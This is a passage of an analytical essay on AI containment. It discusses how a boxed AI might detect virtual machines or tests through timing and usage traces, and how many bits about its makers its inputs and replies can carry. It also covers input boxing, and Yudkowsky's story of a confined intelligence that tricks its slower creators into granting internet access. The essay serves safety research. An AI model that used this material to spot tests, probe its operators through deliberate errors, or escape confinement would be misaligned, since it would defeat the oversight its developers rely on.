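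A hypervisor can falsify the clock, but a program can also compare how long different operations take, so the hypervisor has to keep all of those timings consistent. At the extreme, this means simulating the whole computer. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 10 times for simulators that reproduce the hardware's logic, and about 25,000 times for those that also reproduce the timing of every processor cycle. At the higher figure, one second of work takes almost seven hours. Imitating the local hardware more accurately therefore lengthens the delay, which any contact with the outside world would expose.

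Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues (2008), in *Ether*, took a more hopeful view. Their system, Ether, watches a malicious program from outside its virtual machine, and they worked out five requirements that such an observer must meet to stay hidden:

- It has a higher privilege level than the program can ever reach.
- Any trace it leaves is in a place that the program can read only with the observer's help, so that the observer can falsify the answer.
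- Each basic instruction has the same effect as it would without the observer.
- When the observer interrupts the program, the program afterwards continues as if nothing had happened.
- Every measurement of time gives the result that it would have given without the observer.

Dinaburg and colleagues prove that an observer is undetectable exactly when every malicious program carries out the same sequence of instructions with the observer present as without it. In symbols, T(*P*, *E*) = T(*P*, *A*) for every malicious program *P*, where T is the sequence of instructions, *E* is the environment without the observer and *A* is the same environment with it. This is noninterference again, here requiring that the observer's actions have no effect.

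Ether meets the third requirement by running the program on the real processor. An imitation processor can't guarantee this, because no general procedure can decide whether two processors behave alike for all programs. To meet the fifth requirement, Ether subtracts its own running time from the clock. In a test on 15 tools that disguise malicious code, Ether recovered the hidden code for all 15, while two earlier analysers recovered it for 12 and 6.

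Ether hides the observer but does not try to hide the virtual machine, so its success does not contradict Garfinkel's group. Ether could hide from an AI system that its makers are watching, but not that its environment is artificial. *VIC* (2025), a paper on cheating in video games, notes that the difference between detecting a hypervisor and detecting one that observes is becoming more important. Ether also has no defence against a program that can check the time over a network, and Dinaburg and colleagues wrote "Nothing we can really do" about this in their slides.

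Later researchers have made progress on both sides. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* describes how a program can detect the type of hypervisor that Ether relies on, through timing and the hypervisor's side effects on the processor's caches. *LO-PHI* (2017) attaches instruments to an ordinary physical computer, so there need be no virtual machine to detect. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) presents a system that helps analysts by using a language model to find and neutralise a malicious program's checks.

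Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, proves two theorems about a hypervisor that changes nothing a program can observe and takes up no time. The first is that no program could detect it, because every result and timing would match the bare machine. The second is that it cannot exist on a finite machine. If it behaved exactly like real hardware, a program could install a second copy inside it, a third inside the second, and so on. If each copy needs at least *m* units of memory and the machine has *M*, at most *M*/*m* copies fit. The next copy either fails or forces the hypervisor into extra work that takes time or leaves other traces. Guri extends the result to sandboxes and containers.

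This proof matters less for hiding than it may seem, because Guri compares the virtual machine with the computer it runs on. A hypervisor that presented itself as a slightly smaller and slower computer would fail that comparison, but a program that didn't know the real computer's size couldn't detect the difference. Garfinkel and colleagues have the stronger practical argument, because many of the differences they describe are inconsistencies between parts of the virtual machine.

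Another option is to have a language model simulate the computer by predicting what each command would print. *False Prophets* (2026) explains that this simulation is poor because the model can't accurately predict even the current time, and may lose count or summarise when a program should print the same line a huge number of times.

*A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes how malicious programs first looked for traces of virtual machines, then for odd timing, and then for signs that someone had been using the computer. Earlier researchers had used such signs of use to distinguish real computers from sandboxes with nearly 93 per cent accuracy. An empty computer therefore looks like a sandbox, but the obvious way to make it look used is to fill it with documents and browsing histories, which would give an AI system a lot of the information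 about people that it was meant not to have.

### What a program learns by detecting a virtual machine

An AI agent learns very little about who built it by detecting that it is running in a virtual machine or a container. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers as the most common way to isolate code that agents write, with a new container for each task. One commercial service instead starts a small virtual machine in less than a fifth of a second. Suppose that every test and 95 per cent of real work ran in a container or virtual machine. An agent that initially thought a test and real work equally likely, and then detected either kind of isolation, should raise its probability of a test to only about 51 per cent.

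In 2007, Garfinkel's group predicted that virtual machines would become so common in companies and governments that malware avoiding them would miss many of its most valuable targets. Dinaburg and colleagues predicted the same for home and office computers.

Finding no virtual machine would not be evidence against makers, since people design physical computers too. A program can read a manufacturer's name from a real graphics card as easily as from an imitation one. To conclude that a machine is virtual, a program also needs some information about real ones. A language model may have been trained on processor manuals, but a system trained only on Atari games would have nothing to compare its machine with.

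Files and other runs that developers leave within an AI system's reach can give away much more. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents exploring a simulated island. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the source code of their world, and others came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers then gave each agent a sandbox with its own view of the file system and no network access except to the simulated world.

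### A deterministic function on its own hardware

A more thorough remedy is to run the AI system in such a way that the machine's behaviour cannot affect it. Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to treat everything in the container as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. The result of such a function depends only on its declared inputs. For a language model without tools, this would mean

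answer = f(weights, prompt, seed),

where the seed is a number that the developers supply to settle any random choices. No randomness may come from anywhere else, such as from which of two simultaneous operations happens to finish first.

This function would pass through the same states and give the same answer whether Hana ran it on a fast computer or a slow one, paused it, or went through it one instruction at a time. Her video calls would not affect anything the function computes with, so the system could not learn about them. She could also watch it without the adjustments that Ether has to make, because there would be no clock to correct. Babcock and colleagues want this reproducibility mainly so that developers can study a fault by adding instruments to a system and running it again on the same inputs.

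The hardware also matters because a physical computer only approximates a mathematical function. Babcock and colleagues warn that some computations can disturb a memory chip enough to corrupt its contents. They also want to stop tests on the same hardware from communicating with each other, and to restore the hardware to a pristine state after every test. The surest way to prevent leaks between programs is to give the AI system its own computer. Proctor and Neumann describe systems with unconnected hardware for each secrecy level, a design that rules out covert channels.

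Commercial language models nearly fit this design. Their servers usually process requests from many users together, and the size of the group can affect how the chips round intermediate results, and occasionally which word the model picks, so other users' activity has some influence on the computation. It is hard to see how a model could learn anything from this, since it has access only to the word it picked and not the one it would have picked in a group of a different size.

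The design removes the clock and the neighbours, but not what the weights and the prompt already contain.

Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures take about as much effort as using a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or slow development, and heavy ones severely limit what the system can do. They expected developers in 2016 to adopt only light measures, and thought these would probably not be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

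Making a program deterministic might be a moderate burden if it only answers questions, since running operations in a fixed order gives up some of the speed of parallel chips. Separate hardware is a greater burden. Proctor and Neumann point out that unconnected machines cannot coordinate automatically, so people have to retype data or carry disks between them, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

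The design severely limits an agent because it forbids live tools. Hana's agent could not look up an exchange rate or notice that a command had been stuck for an hour. It could tell which invoices were overdue only if she typed in today's date.

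## How many bits about the creators the declared inputs and outputs can carry

If Hana runs her agent as a deterministic function on its own computer, everything it can learn about her comes from its starting state and the text she gives it. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much it can learn from them. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so developers could rely on it without knowing how intelligent their system was.

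### Why intelligence cannot add information

A result with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is three for one laboratory out of eight. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore define entropy, written H, as the average of this figure over all possible results. It measures how uncertain somebody is before learning the result. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

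I(*C*;*X*) = H(*C*) − H(*C*|*X*),

where H(*C*|*X*) is the uncertainty about *C* that remains once *X* is known.

Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to have built a system, and one uses British spelling 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The system starts with one bit of uncertainty about its maker. After it reads "colour" or "color", it can be 90 per cent sure, which leaves 0.47 bits. The word therefore carries 0.53 bits about the laboratory.

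Now let *C* be the creators, *W* the system's starting state (its code, weights and files), *X* all its inputs and *B* its beliefs. The data processing inequality states that

I(*C*;*B*) ≤ I(*C*;*W*,*X*).

The proof splits the information that *W*, *X* and *B* together carry about the creators in two different ways:

I(*C*;*W*,*X*,*B*) = I(*C*;*W*,*X*) + I(*C*;*B*|*W*,*X*) = I(*C*;*B*) + I(*C*;*W*,*X*|*B*).

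The system forms its beliefs from *W* and *X* alone, so once both are known, the beliefs add nothing about the creators and the term I(*C*;*B*|*W*,*X*) is zero. The last term, I(*C*;*W*,*X*|*B*), cannot be negative, so I(*C*;*B*) is at most I(*C*;*W*,*X*). A cleverer system may get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it.

The inequality holds only if *W* and *X* leave nothing out. *X* has to include whatever arrives through covert channels, and *W* has to include any random numbers the system draws. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin and asks Hana "Are you left-handed?" if it lands heads, or "Are you right-handed?" if it lands tails. Her answer alone carries no information about which hand she uses, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely either way. Her answer and the result of the toss together reveal which hand she uses.

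### When the limit is zero

The right-hand side is zero exactly when every creator the system considers possible would have supplied the same *W* and *X*, or would have chosen among the same options with the same probabilities. The rule about organosilicon octopuses requires this for two kinds of creator.

A program that multiplies whole numbers can be given almost no information about its creators. If its creator, Hana, picks the two numbers by rolling dice, they carry no information about her, because an octopus rolling the same dice would produce each number just as often. The program's code still carries a little information, for example in the largest number it can handle, but the program, like a pocket calculator, has no way to use it.

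A system might instead receive the question "Which medicine brings down a fever in a two-year-old child?" This carries the information that somebody outside uses language, counts years, has children, gets ill in a way that raises body temperature and treats illness with chemicals. Hana could translate the question into a formal notation to hide the English, but the notation would still have to mention the fever and the child.

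Babcock and colleagues would call it heavy containment if developers could put all of a system's computations inside a virtual world and prove that a full description of that world was not enough to deduce anything significant about the world outside. They suspect such a proof may not be tractable. One obstacle is that nobody has a list of possible creators, let alone the probability that each would have written a particular line of code.

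### How much fits through a narrow channel

Developers who cannot get the limit down to zero may still be able to keep it low. The information in *W* and *X* together is the information in *W* plus whatever *X* adds to it:

I(*C*;*W*,*X*) = I(*C*;*W*) + I(*C*;*X*|*W*).

*X* can't add more bits than it takes to record *X* itself, so counting the possible inputs gives a ceiling.

For comparison, 33 bits are enough to single out one living person. They distinguish 2³³ possibilities, or about 8.6 billion, which is slightly more than the world's population. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* uses this figure to explain why researchers keep identifying people in supposedly anonymous data.

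Suppose Hana may answer her agent only by choosing one of four replies. Each reply carries at most two bits, so twenty replies carry at most 40, which is already more than 33. If the agent can also tell which of 16 intervals her reply time falls into, each reply becomes one of 64 combinations and carries up to six bits, for a maximum of 120 bits over twenty replies. She could bring the maximum back to 40 by having the computer deliver every reply at a fixed time.

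Developers can also pass information to a system without sending it anything. If they train 1,000 variants and keep one, their choice puts up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits into *W*. A team that kept the best of 1,000 variants every week for a year could put in more than 500 bits. This is in addition to the information that all the variants share because the same people designed them.

Memory lets these small amounts add up. Babcock and colleagues describe a form of medium containment that prevents a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. A system that is reset after every twenty menu replies never holds more than 40 bits from them, whereas one that remembers a hundred such runs may hold 4,000. Resets no longer prevent this accumulation if the developers train the system's next version on records of the earlier runs, because training moves the information from *X*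 into *W*.

In *33 bits nonsense* (2011), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained that people were citing the 33-bit figure in privacy debates to argue that virtually all information identifies somebody. Bits help identify a person only if they are about that person, so the results of 33 coin tosses identify nobody. It also helps to have a list of people to compare the bits with. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, reports the objection that nobody can prove a combination of traits unique without a perfect register of the population. A system in a sandbox has no such register, so it might have enough bits to pick Hana out of the world's population without being able to tell who she is. But if its weights already narrow its makers down to the 4,000 employees of one company, 12 more bits are enough to single her out.

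The other facts a system might learn about its makers take far fewer bits. Whether humans made it is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries one bit at most. A system that is already 99 per cent sure has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left. Limiting Hana to 40 bits, or even to two, therefore can't guarantee that this fact stays hidden. A limit on bits protects long secrets, such as a password, much better than short ones.

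### What a 500-character prompt can carry

Most people give a language model its task in ordinary writing, which can carry far more bits than a choice from a menu. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) analysed texts written with 93 letters, digits and other symbols. If every symbol were equally likely at every position, each would carry log₂ 93, or about 6.5 bits, and a 500-character prompt could carry about 3,270 bits.

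English uses only a small part of this capacity because much of the text is predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this predictability by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). In 1978, Cover and King had people bet on the next letter and put the upper limit at 1.25 bits per character.

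Researchers can now repeat the guessing game with language models. A model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the average of log₂(1/*p*) for the tokens that actually follow gives an upper estimate of the entropy. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues did this for 925 Reddit stories in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) and got the equivalent of 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character if a token has three or four characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used a method that needs no language model and estimated 0.77 bits per character for long-form English prose.

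By these figures, a 500-character prompt carries about 400 to 600 bits. The true value is probably towards the upper end, because Scheibner and colleagues found that text keeps getting more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and a 500-character prompt is much shorter than that.

These estimates assume a reader who already knows English. A system that had never encountered English could not predict a "u" after a "q", so every regularity in the prompt would be new information to it, and the most it could get from the prompt would be nearer to 3,270 bits. A language model gets less new information from the same prompt because its weights already contain those regularities.

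A prompt can convey far less about its author than the ceiling allows. If Hana picked all 500 characters at random, the prompt would carry the full 3,270 bits but reveal almost nothing about her. The same gap appears in the line of text in which a web browser describes itself to websites. An example from the EFF, a digital rights organisation, has 90 characters, enough for nearly 600 bits if each could be any of the 93 symbols. But the EFF found that these lines carry only about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, meaning that one in every 1,500 internet users sends the same line.

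Calculating how much a prompt conveys about Hana requires knowing what other people would have written in her place. A page of invoice totals in a standard format might carry thousands of bits but reveal little about her, while "Hana here, back from maternity leave" reveals a good deal in 36 characters. A prompt also cannot carry more information about *C* than there is uncertainty in *C*. If the only uncertainty is which of eight equally likely laboratories built the system, even a whole library can carry at most three bits about *C*.

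### What a system can learn by producing outputs

A system learns nothing about its makers by producing an output, because the output depends only on *W* and *X*, which the system already has. It learns something only if a response comes back. That response becomes part of *X*, and the system has some influence over its contents. Hana can send her agent no replies, choose replies from a menu, or write them freely.

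If she sends no replies, she hands over one batch of invoices, lets the agent finish and reads the totals afterwards. The agent may form theories about her from the invoices, but it cannot test them. This works for tasks she can describe completely beforehand and whose results she can check without asking for changes. If she dislikes the totals and runs the same agent again with a better prompt, her changes to the prompt are a reply. The agent can learn from those changes if it remembers the first run. Otherwise it sees only the new prompt.

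Mathematical proof suits this arrangement unusually well. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes a system whose output reports only that it has proved theorems chosen in advance. The input can be nearly as impersonal, since creators very unlike humans could ask the same questions about prime numbers. *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the system cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still delivers something important enough to change larger events. It calls the theorem channel plausibly safe but identifies no way to save the world with it. A system could fall well short of that standard and still be valuable to mathematicians, though it would be of no use to Hana, who needs her invoices read.

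With a menu, she might answer each draft with "correct", "wrong total", "wrong format" or "stop". If the agent could ask her anything and she answered honestly, 17 well-chosen questions with four possible answers each would be enough to single out one person on Earth. The agent can't ask about her with this menu, but it can still choose its mistakes. By making some totals wrong by a penny and others by a thousand pounds, it could find out how carefully she checks and which amounts she cares about.

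The menu makes the agent less useful because Hana can't explain anything she didn't foresee when she wrote it. She can report a wrong total, but not that one supplier always charges for delivery twice. A longer menu would help, but each doubling of its length would let every reply carry up to one more bit.

In free conversation, twenty replies of 500 characters carry roughly 8,000 to 12,000 bits, at least 190 times the menu's 40 bits. The agent can ask about anything, and people who explain their work tend to mention their colleagues, deadlines and reasons. Hana can now explain the delivery charges, but she may also mention who deals with the supplier. She needs free conversation for unexpected cases, where it is hardest to predict what she will give away.

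### Input boxing

Input boxing is meant to limit what a system can do by limiting what it knows, and its supporters express this as a simple condition. Let *I*ₜ be the information a system has at time *t*, and let *I*ₓ be the information about its surroundings that it would need to achieve some outcome *x*. The system cannot achieve *x* while

*I*ₜ < *I*ₓ.

If *x* is the easiest possible escape, a system that meets this condition is input-boxed. *I*ₜ is the information the system started with, plus what it has received, minus what it has used up in acting. The condition contains no term for intelligence, and its supporters assume that the system extracts all the information available to it.

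Treating information as something a system uses up makes sense for facts that its own actions change. If it sees that a door is open and closes it, what it saw no longer describes the door. But Hana remains one of its makers however often the system uses that fact. A related suggestion, to let a system act only on information that is at least a day old, has the same problem. This would hamper a system that trades shares, but a day's delay doesn't make information about who built a system any less useful.

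The idea rests on a theorem about control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about the state of some other system. If *S* is that state and *A* is the controller's action, their result is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(*S*;*A*),

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves, and ΔH_blind is the most that any controller could achieve without observing the state. Each bit that the controller observes buys at most one bit of extra reduction.

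Touchette and Lloyd illustrate it with a system that is in state 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or switch it to the other state. If both states are equally likely and the controller doesn't look, they remain equally likely whatever it does. If it looks first, it can switch every 1 to a 0 and leave every 0 alone, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, and the controller can remove exactly that much uncertainty.

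*Proof Explained* considers only the occasions on which the controller chooses one particular action. On those occasions, it does no better than a blind controller that always chooses this action and faces a narrower range of states, so it cannot beat the blind limit from that narrower starting point. Whatever else it achieves comes from the narrowing, which on average equals the mutual information.

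The theorem is weaker support for input boxing than it first appears, because in some environments an action chosen without any observation can remove all the uncertainty. *Proof Explained* gives the example of a string of five binary digits and an action that turns every possible string into 00000. A controller that chooses this action removes up to five bits of uncertainty without observing any of the digits. Similarly, a system can press a machine's off switch without knowing what the machine was doing. It does need to know what the switch does, but the theorem counts only information about the state, not knowledge of how actions work. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also states the bound for a single action, whereas an agent takes many. The longer paper extends the bound to repeated actions by counting the new information the controller gathers at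 each step.

### The short password

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether *N* extra bits of observation could give a system at most *N* extra bits of influence over its surroundings. The answer was no, and the forum writer dr s explained in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023) that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of influence.

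Wentworth's counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who has seen the password gets all million bits through, while one who has to guess it succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Fifty bits of observation, about as much as in eleven random letters, therefore increase the sender's influence by almost a million bits.

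This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Their blind term is the maximum over every starting situation, including one in which the password is always the same and a blind sender happens to use it. In that situation the blind sender also controls a million bits, so the theorem allows a million bits before any observation is counted. Comparing the controller only with blind controllers in its own starting situation would be more useful here, but *Proof Explained* warns that the inequality is false for that comparison.

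Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is valuable only because it gives the system access to further information, which input boxing also restricts. At any one moment, they argue, the system's use of a password is limited by the information in the password and what the system already knew. This is a fair answer when the password opens an archive that the system wants to read. It works less well for Wentworth's channel, where the sender doesn't need to read anything because the million bits are its own message, which it could have composed without knowing anything about the outside world. The condition *I*ₜ < *I*ₓ still holds, because *I*ₓ is by definition whatever the outcome requires, but *I*ₓ can be tiny compared with the size of the outcome.

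### Whether anybody can estimate the requirement

A theorem in *Do-Divergence* gives *I*ₓ a more practical meaning. It says that the difference in results between a system that observes before it acts and one that takes the same mix of actions blindly is limited by the mutual information between actions and observations. If the blind system would achieve an outcome with probability *q*, the observing system needs at least log₂(1/*q*) bits to achieve it every time. By this measure the password counts as 50 bits, however long the message behind it. An outcome the blind system would achieve once in a million attempts requires about 20 bits, and one it would always achieve requires none.

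A system that has 40 of the password's 50 bits can guess the other ten, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each attempt, so "cannot" is too strong a word. Developers therefore have to limit the number of attempts as well as the number of bits.

The estimate is easy for a cryptographic key, because Hana can generate the key at random and knows how many possible keys there are. If her computer has a 256-bit key and the agent's only information about it comes from twenty menu replies, the agent's chance of guessing the key in one attempt is at most 1 in 2²¹⁶. This limit applies only to guessing the key, and would be irrelevant if a software fault let the agent bypass the lock.

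*I*ₓ is harder to estimate for most outcomes. Estimating it for "the agent persuades Hana to connect it to the internet" requires knowing what fraction of all possible messages would persuade her, which might depend on how tired she was. *I*ₓ is also the smallest requirement over every route to the outcome, so missing the route with the lowest requirement makes the estimate too high, which is the unsafe direction for an error.

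*I*ₜ is also a problem. One of the smaller models that Scheibner and colleagues used has 1.23 billion parameters, or about 20 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. This is an upper limit, and almost none of it concerns Hana's key or her laptop, but a plain count of bits puts the model far above any realistic *I*ₓ before it receives its first prompt. Supporters of input boxing have suggested counting only information that would help with a dangerous action, and they accept that this would give up the guarantee. Somebody would then have to judge which information could help, and a more intelligent system may find a use for facts that look harmless to its makers.

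The same condition applies to awareness if *x* is the outcome that the system correctly concludes that humans made it. *I*ₓ is then at most one bit, and any system that can understand Hana's question about the feverish child probably gets most of that bit from it.

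## How much a capable reasoner can infer from very little data

A ceiling on information limits what a system could learn from its inputs, but does not show how much a real reasoner would extract. The best-known argument that it could extract a great deal is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In the story, humanity is in the position of the confined AI.

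### A message in the stars

In a world where people as able as Einstein are one in a thousand, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the timing looks regular only from Earth. People soon suspect that something like intelligence is behind this, although the more careful ones point out how wide a range of possibilities that covers. They write bright as 1 and dim as 0 and look for structure:

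1. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, so the sequence is highly redundant. Within each group, certain patterns of 8 bits are unusually common.
2. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the sequence begins to repeat itself approximately. This suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row.
3. Neighbouring groups are more alike along the rows than down the columns, which would be odd for an ordinary flat picture.
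4. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Two theories survive years of study. Either the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules.
5. A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects and rule out the leading automaton theories.
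6. A third grid, after another ten years, contains information about acceleration, and physicists revise their equations. The fifth, sixth and seventh grids look almost exactly as predicted.

The researchers also guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from. They show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the grid, then test the students' models on the other 224.

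Thousands of years later, the humans can make out the senders, creatures with tentacles that are trying to teach them a sign for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright, work out how such creatures might have evolved, and eventually trick them into providing internet access. To the senders, who live much more slowly, the whole escape takes three days.

Yudkowsky concludes from the story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the theory it thought most likely. It might even guess the theory from the first frame if that showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from a given amount of data, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But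 he objects that people assume this limit must be near human performance.

### What three frames of an apple contain

A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered this claim in detail in 2023. The question is whether the frames give any reason to believe Einstein's equations, since random typing could also produce the equations.

The first few frames do carry a lot of information, if the system can work out how the camera encodes them. One frame rules out every world that could not have produced it. If the apple turns slightly before the second, the patches near its middle shift more than those near its edges, some patches disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to notice acceleration. With positions *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ and a time *t* between frames, the estimate is

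(*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁)/*t*².

Three frames of a falling object give a single value for its acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check whether the acceleration is constant. After that, additional frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds very little to the first twenty.

None of this explains why the apple falls. In Newton's theory, any two masses *m* and *M* attract each other with a force *GmM*/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Between two apples this force is so weak that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A film of two falling apples therefore seems to contradict the theory, because they drop side by side without visibly approaching each other. To detect such a force in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls of up to 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an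 enclosure to keep out draughts.

To infer Newton's law of gravity from the webcam, the system would have to assume that an unseen object lies below the picture, about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it and with its centre millions of times farther away. Titotal lists explanations that need no such object. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or things might speed up downwards unless something stops them. Even if the system guessed that masses attract, it could not tell whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of distance, because an apple that falls one metre hardly changes its distance from the centre of the Earth. General relativity would be even harder to infer. Astronomers confirmed it through a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and through starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth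 of a degree, as it grazes the sun.

Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of reasoning that Yudkowsky uses as his standard, shows why simpler explanations are favoured. It gives every theory that can be written as a computer program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits. A theory that takes 100 more bits therefore starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and it can make up the difference only by predicting the data better. General relativity and a constant downward pull predict the same pixels for three frames of an apple, so the frames leave the odds between them unchanged, as the neutral inputs do in the octopus example.

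Titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. Neither of the programs that generated them contained Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could have inferred either theory from the pictures.

### Short laws and long links

Some readers replied that a photograph contains much more than the path of an apple. Shadows give the direction of the light, water drops on the apple's skin bend it, and the balance of colours depends on what is glowing and how hot it is. A clever enough system might infer the equations of electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from those equations. But a webcam records only three brightness values at each point, through filters the system knows nothing about. An ordinary camera also adds enough noise to hide the fine detail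 a physicist would want.

A stronger reply concerns length. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν = (8π*G*/*c*⁴)*T*μν.

Solomonoff's prior penalises a program's length, not its running time, so the difficulty of solving Einstein's field equations does not make them less probable. A reasoner that found curved geometry as natural as arithmetic might consider them about as simple as Newton's law of gravity. One reader guessed that all the fundamental laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, whereas a few images contain megabytes of data.

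But the laws on their own don't predict any picture. A complete theory also has to say that there is a planet with apples on it, that a camera is pointing at one of them, and how the camera turns light into numbers. The prior weight is therefore

2^−(length of the laws + length of the link to what the observer sees).

Suppose the true laws take 8,000 bits and the link takes a million. A rival theory whose laws take 20,000 bits but whose link takes only 900,000 would start out 2⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the true one. These figures are invented, and nobody in the discussion worked out the link's real size. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view think it might fit into about a megabyte, in which case a gigabyte of video would be plenty. The claim about three frames looks too strong, and one of the more persuasive defenders declined to defend it. Yudkowsky's broader point, that humans infer far less from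 data than is possible, doesn't depend on that claim.

A system that is curious about its creators would care more about the link than the physical laws, because the link includes the camera, its aim and the decision to show the picture. Several readers noticed this. One argued that an image having been made and presented at all is a lot of evidence, and another that a flat grid of similar neighbouring values suggests designers who live in three dimensions. Computer graphics can hide the makers' physics, but they don't prevent this kind of inference. An apple drawn by an artist is no evidence about gravity, but the artist based its shape on something, so it can still reveal what the makers eat.

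### Contests with pretend aliens

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong tested the story's premise by posting a file that supposedly came from a friend at NASA. Participants, who could work together, had two weeks to find the process that had generated the file, and they found it in two days.

The file consisted of 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, about 134,000 bits in all. The program that generated it starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and reads through it in order, appending numbers to the end as it goes. If the next two numbers, *a* and *b*, are both between −2 and 2, it appends *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and moves forward two places. Otherwise it appends half of the next number and moves forward one place.

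Participants saw that the bytes fell into blocks of eight, and one tried reading each block as a floating-point number, the usual format for storing fractions on computers. The first values were round numbers such as 1.3 and 2.1. Others noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one and that many were next to their own negative. The winner then wrote a short program whose output matched the file exactly.

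The organiser later regretted the format, because every participant's computer could already read it. They also suspected that the NASA story had led many people to reject floating point despite the evidence, because aliens seemed unlikely to use it. If so, a false belief about the maker delayed the discovery of the pattern.

A much harder file followed, with hints. Its creator expected nobody to solve it, and nobody offered a solution in the discussion underneath, which was mostly about how to design better puzzles. A file can come from a short program that nobody is able to find. The first organiser pointed out that the output of a cryptographic random number generator would be nearly impossible to explain, even though the generator is short. Solomonoff induction would find the generator by trying every program, but no physical computer can do that.

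*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a puzzle in which solvers also had to work out what a message was about. Heller posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook as a supposed radio message from a star 50 light years away. The number is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The first page marks the frame, and the next two list the counting numbers and the primes. The other four contain pictures, including one of an alien, each below a length and a time, given in units built from physical constants. Heller asked solvers six questions, including how tall the aliens are (2.45 metres) and how long they live (180 years).

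Within six weeks, 71 people, some of them in teams, had sent in 66 correct solutions, only about half of which were independent. Heller gave hints, including that the message was a black-and-white picture, and most of the correct answers came after somebody had posted a spoiler. The questions also helped, because a solver who knows that one of the numbers is a body height has much less to work out than one who finds a number above a drawing.

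Heller thinks a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because cultures are no longer independent of one another. The solvers lived mostly in western Europe and on the east coast of North America, and about two thirds had a university degree, often in a natural science. One of them noticed that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. The connection was a coincidence, but if it had been intended, it would have been a striking clue that the senders had inherited our way of dividing circles.

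The designers of *A Sign in Space*, an art project supported by the European Space Agency (ESA), tried to keep their own culture out of its message. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* reports that the artist Daniela de Paulis and two co-authors ruled out a message based on language and had doubts even about using mathematics, because societies represent it differently. A spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the message in May 2023. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that an online community of 5,000 people took 10 days to extract it from the raw radio signal. The message was an image of 8.2 kilobytes, or roughly 65,000 bits, with five clusters of white dots on black.

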